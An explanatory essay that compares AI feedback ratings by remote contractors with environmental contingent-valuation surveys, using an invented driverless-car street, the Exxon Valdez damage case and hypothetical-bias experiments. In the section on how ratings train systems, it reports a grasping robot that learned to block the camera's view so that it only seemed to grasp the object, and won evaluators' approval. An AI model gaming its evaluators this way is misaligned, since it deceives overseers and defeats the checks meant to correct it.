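# Stated preferences of remote raters and the interests of people affected by AI systems

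## How ratings and surveys came to stand in for people's interests

A stated preference is what a person says they would choose, or how they rate an option, rather than what they do when the choice is real. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) pay people to judge recordings of what their systems do, and use the judgments to train and test those systems. Environmental economists ask households what they would pay to protect something that nobody sells, such as an unspoiled coast. Both groups turn answers given from far away into numbers, which other people then treat as measures of benefit or harm. Economists have argued for more than thirty years over whether their numbers should be treated this way, and much of what they found also applies to AI ratings.

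The example used throughout is invented. Early in the morning, a driverless car turns into a narrow residential street, stops behind a delivery van, and then edges round it close to the kerb. A woman who lives on the street is standing at that kerb with her son. She cannot tell whether the car has detected them, so she pulls him back. Thirty more such cars will pass before evening. She is a bystander, a person who lives with an AI system's actions without being its user or having chosen it. Some weeks later, a ten-second clip from the car's cameras goes to a contractor in another country, but not to the woman. The contractor sees that the car kept its speed down and hit nothing, and gives it six out of seven. The contractor is a remote rater, a person paid to judge recorded AI behaviour who was not present and does not live with the result.

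### How a rating trains a system

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula for considerate driving, so a developer can build the reward out of human judgments instead, in a cycle of four steps:

1. The system acts, and the developer takes short samples from the record of what it did.
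2. Raters compare two samples and pick the better one, or give each sample a score.
3. A second program, the reward model, adjusts its own numbers until they predict the raters' judgments.
4. The system trains towards behaviour to which the reward model gives high numbers. The new behaviour supplies new samples, and the cycle starts again.

The resident takes no part in any of the four steps. At most, she appears at the edge of the picture in the first. What happened to her can change the car's behaviour only if a rater notices her and correctly guesses what it was like to be at the kerb as the car passed.

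Researchers had trained simple systems on human ratings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method worked on much harder tasks. Their raters, mostly contractors, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better clip, a tie or "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned to move almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also trained a backflip, which had no ready-made reward, using about 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

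The mathematics of the third step is short. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the numbers add up to a total. If clip A has the total R_A and clip B the total R_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If two clips have equal totals, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is one half, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73 per cent for the higher clip. Training adjusts the totals until the predictions fit the raters' choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a ten per cent chance that a rater answers at random, to allow for slips. Only the difference between totals enters the formula, so the totals have no natural zero, and the team rescaled the numbers to a standard spread before using them. A high total therefore means that raters would probably prefer the clip to others, but it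 does not measure how much people affected by the system gain or lose.

Raters' preferences depend heavily on what the developer tells them to look for. The contractors had written instructions for each task. They were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only by what they saw in it. For the racing game Enduro, they were to favour passing as many cars as possible. In a separate run the researchers instead rewarded keeping level with the other cars, and after roughly 1,300 comparisons the system did that for much of the time. The method taught both styles of driving. The other cars in Enduro have no real drivers, so leaving their drivers out of the instructions harmed no one. Instructions for the resident's street that covered only smooth and lawful driving would leave out a real person.

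Raters who judge by video can also miss what the camera doesn't show. OpenAI's own account of its work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, so training rewarded what looked like success from one viewpoint. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth. This worked because the missing fact was a visible one. A rater could not have learned from such lines that the woman at the kerb was frightened, or that this was the thirtieth car.

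Ratings can still be useful. For the backflip, everything that mattered was in the clip, and OpenAI reports that human feedback produced a more elegant flip than a formula that took its researchers two hours to write. The problem arises when a developer treats a rating of what is in the clip as a measure of its effect on people outside it.

### Asking what a loss is worth

When economists tried to put a price on damage to nature, they could work out only part of it from market prices and people's behaviour. If an oil spill kills fish, the fishing fleet loses roughly the market value of the missing catch, minus what it would have spent to bring it in. Hotels can compare a bad season with a normal one. But Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, point out that people who never go near a bay or a river may still get satisfaction from its existence.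 Economists call the value people place on things they never use or visit passive-use value. Breedlove (1999), in *Natural Resources*, a background paper for the US Congress, traces the idea to a 1967 article by the economist John Krutilla and includes in it the wish to leave something intact for later generations. People who hold only this kind of value have no trips to cancel after a spill, so economists can't work out their loss from what they do.

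Contingent valuation is a survey method in which people state what they would pay for a described change in a good that has no market price, or how they would vote on it. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the imaginary market or ballot that the interviewer describes. In some surveys, people state the largest sum they would give. In others, they say how they would vote in a referendum. In a typical referendum question, the interviewer describes a programme to prevent oil spills, explains that it would add a one-time charge of $60 to the household's federal taxes, and asks whether the respondent would vote for it.

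A "yes" vote at $60 shows only that the programme is worth at least that much to the person, so researchers quote a different price to each of several randomly chosen groups. The share of "yes" votes should fall as the price rises. Researchers can use the pattern of that fall to estimate the spread of values in the population, including the median, which is the price at which half would still vote in favour.

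A question like this measures willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or prevent a harm. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a harm. The two can differ widely, particularly for things that money cannot replace, and a person's income limits only the first. In principle, which measure to use depends on who holds the right. If the public already owns a clean coast, the survey should ask what people would accept to give it up. Likewise, if the resident is entitled to a street where she need not pull her child back from the kerb, her willingness to pay for fewer cars is the wrong measure, and probably too low. Nearly all surveys still ask about willingness to pay because, according to Arrow and colleagues, researchers feared unrealistically high answers to the compensation question.

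### The spill and the lawsuit

For some twenty years, contingent valuation was a specialist's tool. Then, on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. It was the largest tanker spill in US history at the time, and the oil fouled more than 1,000 miles of shoreline.

In the same year a federal appeals court decided *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*. Ten states and three environmental organisations had challenged the department's rules for assessing damage under Superfund, the federal law on hazardous waste. Breedlove explains that those rules allowed officials to count existence value, and to use contingent valuation, only where they could find no use value. The court struck down this restriction and held that the public could recover passive-use losses. It also rejected an industry challenge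 to any use of contingent valuation, accepting the method as long as its users took care "to eliminate undue upward biases". Survey answers could now help determine how much a company owed in damages. In 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the rules for assessing damage from oil spills to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency.

Alaska was suing Exxon and commissioned a survey. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992), in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, spent eighteen months developing it, with focus groups and four pilot surveys. They drew 1,599 dwellings at random from across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 per cent once they had set aside empty homes and households that spoke no English. The interviews took place face to face and had a median length of 40 minutes.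 Nearly half of that went on maps, photographs and explanation, all leading up to one decision. (The contractors in the 2017 experiments took a few seconds over each of theirs.)

The interviewer told respondents that without action another spill like the first would almost certainly strike the Sound within ten years, and described a fleet of escort ships that would prevent the damage. Respondents then voted on whether to fund the fleet through a one-off tax, and voted again at a higher or lower price. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), a later account by the same team, reports that in the first vote 67 per cent were in favour at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. The original study used both votes to estimate a median willingness to pay of $31 per household. Multiplied by 90.8 million English-speaking households,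 that came to $2.8 billion.

The team called this a lower bound because they had asked what people would pay, although they thought compensation was the right measure, had counted "not sure" as "no", and had shown no pictures of oiled birds. They had also used the median. A sum meant to cover everybody's loss should be based on the mean, which is higher because a minority would pay a great deal. But the mean depends on the values assigned to people who accepted even the highest price they were asked about. From the same interviews, Carson and colleagues in 2003 put the total at $4.87 billion with the most cautious version of the mean and $7.19 billion with a more flexible one. Anyone who cites a survey total or an average rating ought to say how it was calculated from the answers.

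The sample contained no Alaskan households because the random draw grouped Alaska with Hawaii and happened to select Honolulu. This did not undermine the study's purpose, which was to measure passive-use value, since most people who fish or boat in the Sound live in Alaska. Commercial fishermen pursued their losses through separate private claims. The $2.8 billion therefore does not estimate how the spill affected people who live along the Sound.

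The case never reached trial. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages and restitution, in addition to the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) compares the survey's figure with critical economists' $4 million estimate of the direct losses from spoiled recreation in the Sound. Carson led the survey and is hardly neutral, but the gap explains why the dispute was so heated, since almost all the money at issue under that heading depended on whether one believed the interviews.

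Exxon had paid for its own research for the case. After the settlement it held a conference to present the results, which appeared in 1993 in a volume edited by the economist Jerry Hausman. The general conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable. Critics held that respondents often did not understand what they were pricing and had no reason to take the question seriously, since their answers had no consequences. Exxon, which would have had to pay damages, thus financed the leading attack on the method after the state seeking those damages had financed the leading survey. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to prefer evidence that others can repeat, though they don't prove that either side was wrong.

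NOAA still had to write its rules, and its general counsel, Thomas Campbell, appointed a panel of six to advise on the method, led by the Nobel prize-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The other members were the economists Edward Leamer, Paul Portney and Roy Radner and the survey researcher Howard Schuman. Solow and Schuman had earlier advised the Alaska survey, though its authors took sole responsibility for it. The panel reported in January 1993 and gave the method guarded approval, under strict conditions.

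### Whose loss it is

Economists now study AI feedback as part of economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a chapter on it, including a section on whose preferences a system should learn. The lessons of the oil spill may seem to apply directly to the rater and the resident, because raters and survey respondents both judge from far away, using pictures and a description that somebody else prepared, and neither has to live with a wrong answer as a person on the spot does.

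The comparison fails in one respect, because the rater is not reporting a loss of their own. A household in Ohio that voted for the escort ships was a long way from Alaska, but both the money and the regret at the ruin of a place it would probably never see were its own. It could exaggerate or answer carelessly, but no one else was in a better position to know. The rater who gives the car six out of seven has lost nothing on that street, so the score can be evidence of the resident's welfare only as a proxy judgment, which is one person's estimate of how good or bad something is for another. The Ohio household would have been in the same position if the interviewer had asked how much the spill had harmed a fisherman in Valdez.

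A rating can be wrong for the same reasons as a survey answer, and also because the rater is mistaken about somebody else's life. Higher pay and more careful questions may reduce the first kind of error, but they do not give the rater knowledge of what the affected person experienced.

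## Theory: what must hold for an outsider's judgment to track welfare

Before asking whether the contractor's six out of seven is right, one needs a definition of what the score ought to measure. The simplest is that the welfare effect of an action is the sum of its effects on everyone it touches. Let w_i be the effect of one event on person i, in points that mean the same for everybody, and let n_i be the number of times the event happens to that person. Then

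W = n_1 × w_1 + n_2 × w_2 + n_3 × w_3 + ...

The formula requires points to mean the same for everybody. This is a large assumption, because nobody has a way to measure one person's fright against another's lateness. But a developer who averages ratings and trains a car on the result has already made some such comparison, and the formula at least makes it explicit.

A rating depends on what the recording shows, the rater's values, the instructions and error. In the same notation,

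R = c_1 × s_1 × g_1 + c_2 × s_2 × g_2 + ... + e.

Here s_i is 1 if the recording shows the effect on person i and 0 if it does not. The rater's guess at the size of that effect, g_i, depends on his values and what he knows about lives like that person's. The instructions and the choice of clips determine c_i, the number of times he counts the person. The last term, e, is error. Raters do not actually do this arithmetic, but the formula helps locate where a score goes wrong.

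### Order and size

Ratings put actions in the right order if the action with the higher W always gets the higher R. A stricter standard also requires the sizes of the differences to be right, so that a drop in R from seven to six always stands for the same loss of W as a drop from six to five.

An invented example shows why the stricter standard matters. Suppose raters give seven to a trip that disturbs nobody, six to a trip that startles someone, and five to a trip that knocks down a cyclist. The first has no effect on welfare, the second reduces welfare by 1 point, and the third reduces it by 100, so the ratings rank the trips correctly. Now compare two cars over ten trips each. The first car disturbs nobody on nine trips and knocks down a cyclist on the tenth, so its ratings total 68. The second startles someone on every trip, so its ratings total 60. A developer who goes by the ratings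 will choose the first car, although it did 100 points of harm and the second did 10.

Training on comparisons makes the problem worse, because a rater who only picks the better clip never says how much better it is. The reward model has to infer the size of a difference from how often raters choose each side. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the learned scores rank options by their Borda count when the judgments come from people in different circumstances and the model has no data on those circumstances. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a pairwise choice against the others. Their example is an imaginary assistant for college applicants, most of whose users come from high-income families. Most users would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income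 students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The majority gains slightly, and poorer students lose advice that would have shown them how to afford college.

The same thing can happen on the resident's street. Suppose a shortcut along it saves eight passengers 1 point each and takes 20 points from each of two residents, a net loss of 32. If all ten people compare the shortcut with the main road, eight choose the shortcut. By the formula for clip comparisons, the reward model learns to score the shortcut ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher than the main road. The difference would be the same if each resident lost 2,000 points, or if each lost only 2 and the shortcut were worth taking. Replacing contractors with residents would not fix this, because everyone affected already took part in the comparison. Asking people how much they gain or lose might. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show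 that a model fitted by least squares to numerical utilities recovers their average, though this helps only if people state the true amounts.

### Four conditions

Putting the two formulas side by side shows what would make R equal W for every action:

1. The recording shows the harm (s_i = 1).
2. The rater understands the affected person's situation well enough to judge how large the harm is (g_i = w_i).
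3. The rater has reason to take care, which keeps e small.
4. The count includes everyone affected, as many times as the action affects them (c_i = n_i).

These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. A developer chooses between actions, so only the difference between two ratings matters. A rater can miss a harm that both actions cause equally without changing the choice, and a rater who underestimates every effect by half will still rank the actions correctly. The choice can go wrong when the rater misses more of one action's effects than of the other's. A rater watching through a forward-facing camera, for instance, misses more of what matters when a car reverses than when it drives forward.

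Understanding is the hardest condition to check. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), argued that we have no direct experience of what other people feel and can only imagine what we would feel in their place. The contractor can imagine himself at the kerb, but he is likely to do so without a child to look after and knowing that the car hit nobody.

The woman did not have this knowledge, but her fright was more than subjective. *Objectivity and Position* (Sen, 1992) argues that how a thing appears from a given position is an objective matter. Anyone on earth can confirm that the moon looks small from here. A terrified man who mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun is wrong about the umbrella, but others who know the state he was in can understand what he saw. If the car's log shows that it had detected the child all along, the woman was wrong about the danger, but she was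 still frightened. A rater who scores her fright as zero because the car was safe has judged the car's safety and left out its effect on her.

Averaging reduces the random errors that careless raters make. With a hundred independent raters, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one rater's. But a person who earns a few cents a clip has a strong incentive to use a quick rule, such as giving six out of seven to any clip without a collision, and if the others use it too, hiring more of them won't reduce the error it causes.

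### One minute, forty times a night

This example uses invented numbers and concerns only the count. Between trips, a driverless car on the woman's street can wait at the kerb for a minute with its engine running, which lowers the nearest household's welfare by 1 point. Or it can reverse into a parking bay with its warning beeper sounding and switch off until morning, which lowers that household's welfare by 10 points. A rater watches one clip of each. Assume he sees everything and judges both events exactly. He prefers the idling car, and he is right about those two clips.

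But the idling car keeps leaving and coming back, forty times a night. The parked car beeps once.

| Action | Effect of one event | Events per night | Effect of the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle at the kerb for a minute | −1 | 40 | −40 |
| Reverse into the bay and switch off | −10 | 1 | −10 |

Over the night, parking is better by 30 points. The preferred action changes even though the rater judged both clips correctly, because the two actions happen at different rates. If the car also had to reverse into the bay forty times, idling would still be better, at 40 points of harm against 400. The developer therefore has to know how often each action would happen, not just that idling is common. In this case, idling is worse if there are more than ten stops for each parking manoeuvre.

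The multiplication assumes that the fortieth stop is as bad as the first. If each stop is a tenth of a point worse than the one before, because the woman is lying awake waiting for it, the night's total is 118 points. If she gets used to the noise, the total is less than 40, but parking remains the better choice unless it falls below 10.

Averaging ratings discards the number of clips, so forty clips scored −1 get the same average as one. Adding the scores keeps the number, but a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If we add 3 to both scores, idling goes from −1 to +2 and reversing from −10 to −7. The order of the clips and the 9-point gap between them stay the same, but forty stops now total +80, and idling wins again. So even ratings that get every difference right can't be used to judge the whole night until somebody fixes a zero. The obvious zero is the same minute on the same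 street with no car in it, and raters could score each clip by how much better or worse it is than that.

### Preferences as evidence

The model treats w_i, the real effect on a person, as known. Economists usually infer it from what people prefer, and that inference needs its own defence. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. (Daniel Hausman, the philosopher, is not the Jerry Hausman who edited the Exxon conference papers.) They conclude that satisfying preferences is not what welfare consists in, but that preferences are evidence of welfare, and are reliable evidence only when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

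Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects to the evidential view on the ground that nobody has yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough evidence of welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also rejects the evidential view and maintains that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even those that are both informed and rational.

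The dispute hardly needs settling for remote ratings, because on all these views the preferences that bear on the woman's welfare are her own. A contractor who picks the smoother clip because he would enjoy riding in that car may be self-interested and well informed, and if so, his choice is good evidence of which car would suit him. If he instead tries to choose on her behalf, he is making a proxy judgment, which Hausman and McPherson's defence does not cover.

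Their conditions also apply to the woman. If she wrongly believes that the cars film her son and that the operator sells the pictures, her wish to be rid of the cars is weaker evidence of how they affect her.

### Counting the same benefit twice

Concern for other people causes a further problem when an analyst adds up the answers. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share a home but keep separate budgets. They can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study, worth $100 a month to Alice, and a lounge, worth $100 a month to Bob. Each also wants the other to be happy, and would pay $50 a month for the other to have their room. If an analyst asks what the apartment is worth to each of them, both answer $150, so the analyst reports a benefit of $300 and recommends renting it.

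Suppose they take it and split the rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and loses $25. Each also minds the other's loss, at half its size, and so ends up the equivalent of $37.50 worse off. In general, if the extra rent is p, each person's gain is

(100 − p/2) + ½ × (100 − p/2),

which is positive only when p is below $200, the sum of the two private values. The $300 was wrong because it included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge and left out her regret at his share of the rent.

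The answer changes if the altruism is paternalistic. A paternalistic altruist cares about one aspect of another person's life, such as health, regardless of that person's own preferences. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have a lounge because she thinks he ought to rest, and she does not care what it costs him. Bob feels the same way about her study. The $50 is then a benefit with no matching cost. At a rent of $250, each pays $125, receives $150 worth of what they want, and gains $25. The correct ceiling on the rent is now $300.

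Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, a paper in the Exxon conference volume, used the first of these results to criticize contingent valuation. Bergstrom reports that Milgrom thought only private values should be counted in the sum, and that the economist Michael Hanemann replied that a value held for altruistic reasons is as legitimate as any other. McConnell (1997), in *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?*, showed that the implications of altruism for benefit-cost analysis depend on whether the altruist is paternalistic. Altruistic values can be large. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

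His own position is more qualified than Milgrom's. If a project's private values together exceed its cost, the cost can be shared in a way that leaves everyone better off, even when people care about one another. A project that fails this test may still be worth doing, since people sometimes accept a loss for the sake of someone they care about.

Researchers still dispute whether a well-designed survey avoids the trap. Carson, Nicholas Flores and Norman Meade argue that a referendum question does, because it tells people what the plan would cost everyone else. Johansson and Kriström (2021) disagree in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*. In their numerical example, an altruist's private value for a project is 198. If the other person values it at 394, she will vote for it at any price up to about 264 that both must pay, because the other person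 still comes out ahead. If the other person values it less, she may vote for it only up to about 159. Her vote is sincere in both cases, but the figure an analyst takes from it is not her private value. This seems right, and it means the analyst would have to know how much the altruist thinks others gain, as well as what the project costs them.

Adding up ratings creates the same problem. Suppose two neighbours each lose 1 point of sleep, and each minds the other's loss half as much as their own. If someone asks how bad the night was, each will report 1.5 points, for a total of 3. A passenger whom neither of them knows, and who also lost 1 point, will report 1. People with concerned neighbours therefore count for more than strangers. No one should add remote ratings to the residents' own reports either, since a rater who has done the job properly has already included the residents. Ten raters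 who dislike a clip are giving ten estimates of one harm, so the developer should average them.

If a contractor holds the paternalistic view that streets ought to be silent, whatever the people who live there would like, that is a real preference, and an economist may count what he would pay for silence as a value of his own. But his view cannot serve as an estimate of a resident's welfare, because by definition it ignores what the resident wants.

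### Citizens and consumers

Some answers are not about anybody's welfare. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), Sagoff argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community, and that the two often conflict. He uses himself as an example. He once saved fifty dollars by getting out of traffic tickets through a corrupt judge, then later helped vote the judge out of office. He speeds, but wants the police to enforce the speed limit. His car leaks oil and has an "Ecology Now" sticker on it. He thinks that asking which of these preferences are his true ones, and then pricing them, is the wrong way to decide what the law should be. As he remarks, nobody asks economists how much they would pay for their belief in efficiency; they are expected to give reasons for it.

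Sen had drawn a related distinction between sympathy and commitment in *Rational Fools* (1977). A blog post, *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), quotes his example of hearing that others are being tortured. Your concern is sympathy if the news makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. If you give $50 out of commitment, an economist who infers welfare from choices will record a benefit to you of at least $50, although you are $50 poorer and feel no better.

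Aldred (1994), in *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, applies this to surveys about nature. He proposes that the value people place on a thing's mere existence is largely commitment, and so doesn't measure their well-being. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson had written that people who choose on ethical grounds do gain, because they get utility from living up to norms they have adopted. Aldred replies that this holds in every case only if welfare is defined as whatever a person prefers, which makes the claim true by definition. Carson, Flores and Meade take the standard economic view that the source of a person's utility is irrelevant. That is a fair rule for deciding whether a household's vote on escort ships should count, but it doesn't mean the vote shows how the household is doing, let alone how anyone else is.

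Raters can switch roles in much the same way. A contractor who marks a car down for crossing a solid white line on an empty road is probably judging as a citizen, since nobody was there to be harmed. So is one who marks it up because he thinks driverless cars are good for society. Both opinions may be sound, but a developer who wants to know about welfare should ask how the car's action affected the woman at the kerb, and ask separately whether cars ought to behave that way.

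### The case for detachment

Nothing so far shows that the woman would be a better judge than the contractor, and there is a serious argument that she would be a worse one. Smith compares moral judgment with eyesight. From where he sits writing, a huge landscape of woods and mountains seems no larger than the little window he sees it through. He can compare the landscape with his room only by imagining himself about equally far from both. In the same way, a small interest of our own looks bigger than the greatest concern of a stranger. To compare them fairly, Smith writes, we must look at both "with the eyes of a third person", an outsider with no ties to either side.

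The woman on the street weighs a minute of noise against a wait that someone else bears, while the passenger in the car weighs their own wait against noise that someone else hears. Both are parties to the case, but the contractor has no connection with either. Smith required this distance, though it had looked like a defect. The contractor can also compare this street with hundreds of others, which the woman cannot do.

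An outsider also lacks the motive to exaggerate that people have when their answers decide where the traffic goes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that learning from pooled preferences can reward people who misreport theirs. If residents' complaints steered the cars, traffic would move from the street whose residents complained most to the street whose residents complained least. An outsider can also speak for people who are not there to be asked. Sen observes that an agreement among a fixed group of insiders breaks down when the decision affects who will be in the group, but a spectator can still judge. One example is a policy that changes who moves to the street over the next ten years.

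Affected people can also misjudge their own welfare. In Sen's comparison of Indian states around 1990, Kerala had a life expectancy of more than 70 years, against a national average of 57, but also by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had extremely high death rates but reported very little illness. People with more schooling and more access to doctors were better at noticing what was wrong with them. In Bengal in 1944, after the famine, many widowers complained of indifferent health, but widows hardly did. Allocating doctors by the number of complaints would have sent them to the wrong people.

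This argument succeeds against any proposal to let the loudest residents set the scores, but Smith requires more of his third person than distance. He imagines a humane European who learns that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life, and returns to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he will sleep soundly after the ruin of a hundred million people if he has never seen them. He is completely detached from them and feels almost nothing for them. For Smith, conscience and reason stop such a man from sacrificing the hundred million to save his finger, because they make him count himself as only one among many.

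In the model, detachment improves the weights but not the guesses. A contractor with no stake in the street is less likely to count the woman's points double, or the passenger's at half, but he is no better at guessing how many points either of them lost. In Sen's account of objectivity, a view that does not depend on any one position has to start from what people observe in particular positions and then go beyond it. On this account, the residents and passengers would first report what happened to them, and somebody with no stake would then check the reports against other evidence and weigh them. A rater who has only the clip has to weigh the losses without those reports.

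### Consent and rights

Even if a rater met all four conditions, so that R equalled W, the score would still omit some of the woman's claims. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen imagines Natasha, who has decided after reflection to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay at home, they wrong her. If they instead order her to go out, she does what she had planned, but they have still taken the decision away from her. A person can therefore be wronged both in what happens to her and in who decides it, and a comparison of Natasha's evenings can detect only the first.

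The cars might do the woman more good than harm. Suppose cheap rides are worth 5 points a week to her and the noise takes away 4. If nobody asked the residents before sending the cars down their street, she can accept both numbers and still object. Subtracting a point for her resentment wouldn't account for her objection, which would be just as good if she were even-tempered and felt none, or if the cars had been filming her front door for a year without her knowledge.

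Sagoff encountered this problem at a meeting in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the government had buried radioactive waste from the wartime atomic bomb project. Parents there had learned of leukaemia cases among local children. One speaker suggested that the residents would choose to live near the site if they knew the scientific facts and could choose in a free market. He later told Sagoff that they were "neurotic". He may have been right about the risk, but the residents wanted a say in the matter, and he gave them an estimate of what they would have chosen. Sen argues more generally that an impartial spectator's verdict, however fair, lacks the ethical force of an arrangement that the people involved have agreed to.

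Smith's spectator doesn't simply add up points, either. Smith writes that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even though the poor man might gain much more than the rich man loses. If some of the resident's claims are of this kind, even a large benefit to passengers does not cancel them.

Nobody can run a public street by unanimous consent, because if every resident had a veto, there would be no buses or ambulances. Smith's rule against hurting others for one's own benefit can hardly cover every minute of engine noise. Towns therefore settle most such matters by votes, traffic law and a few firm rights, such as the right not to be knocked down or secretly filmed. These rules determine which actions are open to the car. Ratings can help a developer choose among those actions, but they cannot show that the residents have agreed to any of them.

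## Experiments comparing hypothetical answers with real choices

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say when nothing is at stake for them and what they do when something is. A household that tells an interviewer it would pay $60 for escort ships loses nothing if the bill never comes, just as a contractor loses nothing by scoring a clip carelessly. Economists have measured this bias since 1972, when Peter Bohm compared what people said they would pay to see a television programme with what they actually paid.

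The usual design uses two matched groups. Researchers ask the first group what they would pay for something, then offer it to the second group in the same words for real payment. If the first group states $30 on average and the second pays $20, the ratio is 1.5, and researchers treat the extra 50% as bias. This is easy with private goods. When a team sold pints of strawberries in the 1980s, hypothetical buyers gave much the same values as real ones. Public goods such as a healthy river are harder to sell, because people who refuse to pay still get them.

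### Two trout streams

In *Field Testing Existence Values*, Duffield and Patterson (1991) compared hypothetical answers with real choices about two small creeks in Montana that ran nearly dry in drought years. One is a spawning stream for the last river-dwelling Arctic grayling in the lower 48 states, the other for a rare cutthroat trout. A new state law let the wildlife department lease water from willing sellers and leave it in the creeks. The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, set up a trust fund to pay for the leases. Few people fish for the grayling, so the researchers expected most of the value to be passive-use value.

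In November 1990 they wrote to almost 9,000 people with Montana fishing licences, half of them from other states. The largest group got a letter from the charity asking them to enclose a donation. A second group got the same brochure on the same letterhead, but their letter said it was not a request for money and asked whether they would give, and how much, if someone contacted them in the next month. Both letters suggested amounts from $10 to $250.

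| | Residents, cash | Residents, hypothetical | Non-residents, cash | Non-residents, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of letters answered | 9.0% | 19.1% | 12.9% | 27.3% |
| Share of those answering who gave, or said they would | 12.7% | 33.2% | 44.3% | 56.3% |
| Average gift per giver | $17.69 | $14.92 | $28.43 | $31.85 |
| Average gift per letter delivered | $0.20 | $0.88 | $1.63 | $4.74 |

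Hypothetical givers named about the same sums as real givers sent, and the small differences could be due to chance, but there were far more hypothetical givers. Per letter delivered, the hypothetical amount was 4.4 times the cash amount for residents and 2.9 times for non-residents. Twice as many people answered a letter that did not ask for money (first row), which alone accounts for a factor of two.

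The size of the bias therefore depends on which people are counted. For residents, the ratio is 0.8 among those who gave, 2.1 among those who answered and 4.4 among all who were sent a letter. The 4.4 figure is right if everyone who didn't answer would have paid nothing, and the 2.1 figure is right if they were like the people who did. The experiment can't show which is right, because the researchers thought it unethical to write again to people they had asked for money.

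A third group got a hypothetical question from the University of Montana, with no brochure and no named fund. This group did get reminders, and about three quarters answered after up to four mailings. Among residents who answered, only 20 per cent said they would give, compared with 33 per cent for the charity's hypothetical letter. The reminders don't explain this, because the share was nearly as low in the first week, before any had gone out. More likely, people found it harder to refuse a charity than a university, even when the question was hypothetical.

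Real gifts can also understate how much people value the fish, because an angler who would gladly pay $20 if everyone had to may give nothing and let others pay to save the grayling. Duffield and Patterson admit in a note that the cash figure may therefore not measure true value at all. The hypothetical figure can err in the opposite direction, since someone who wants the fund to exist has a reason to promise a gift so that the fundraising goes ahead. A ratio of three or four between the two figures combines exaggerated promises with real gifts that understate value.

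### How large the gap is

John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experiments in 2001 and concluded that people overstate their values by a factor of about 3 when the choice is hypothetical. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, drew on much the same literature and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35.

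The two teams used different criteria for including studies. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and actual values, and kept 28 of them, with 83 comparisons. They excluded studies of willingness to accept and studies that used different methods to measure the hypothetical and real values. List and Gallet had only eight observations of willingness to accept, and two of these, from a single experiment, had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others. That experiment used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones, so the change of method may have caused some of the gap.

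The choice of average matters too. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the 83 ratios run from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few enormous ones pull the mean up to 2.60, almost double the median. So "people exaggerate by a third" (the median) and "people exaggerate more than twofold" (the mean) can both be fair descriptions of the same data. The median is better for guessing how far off a typical survey is, but the mean also reflects the surveys that went badly wrong.

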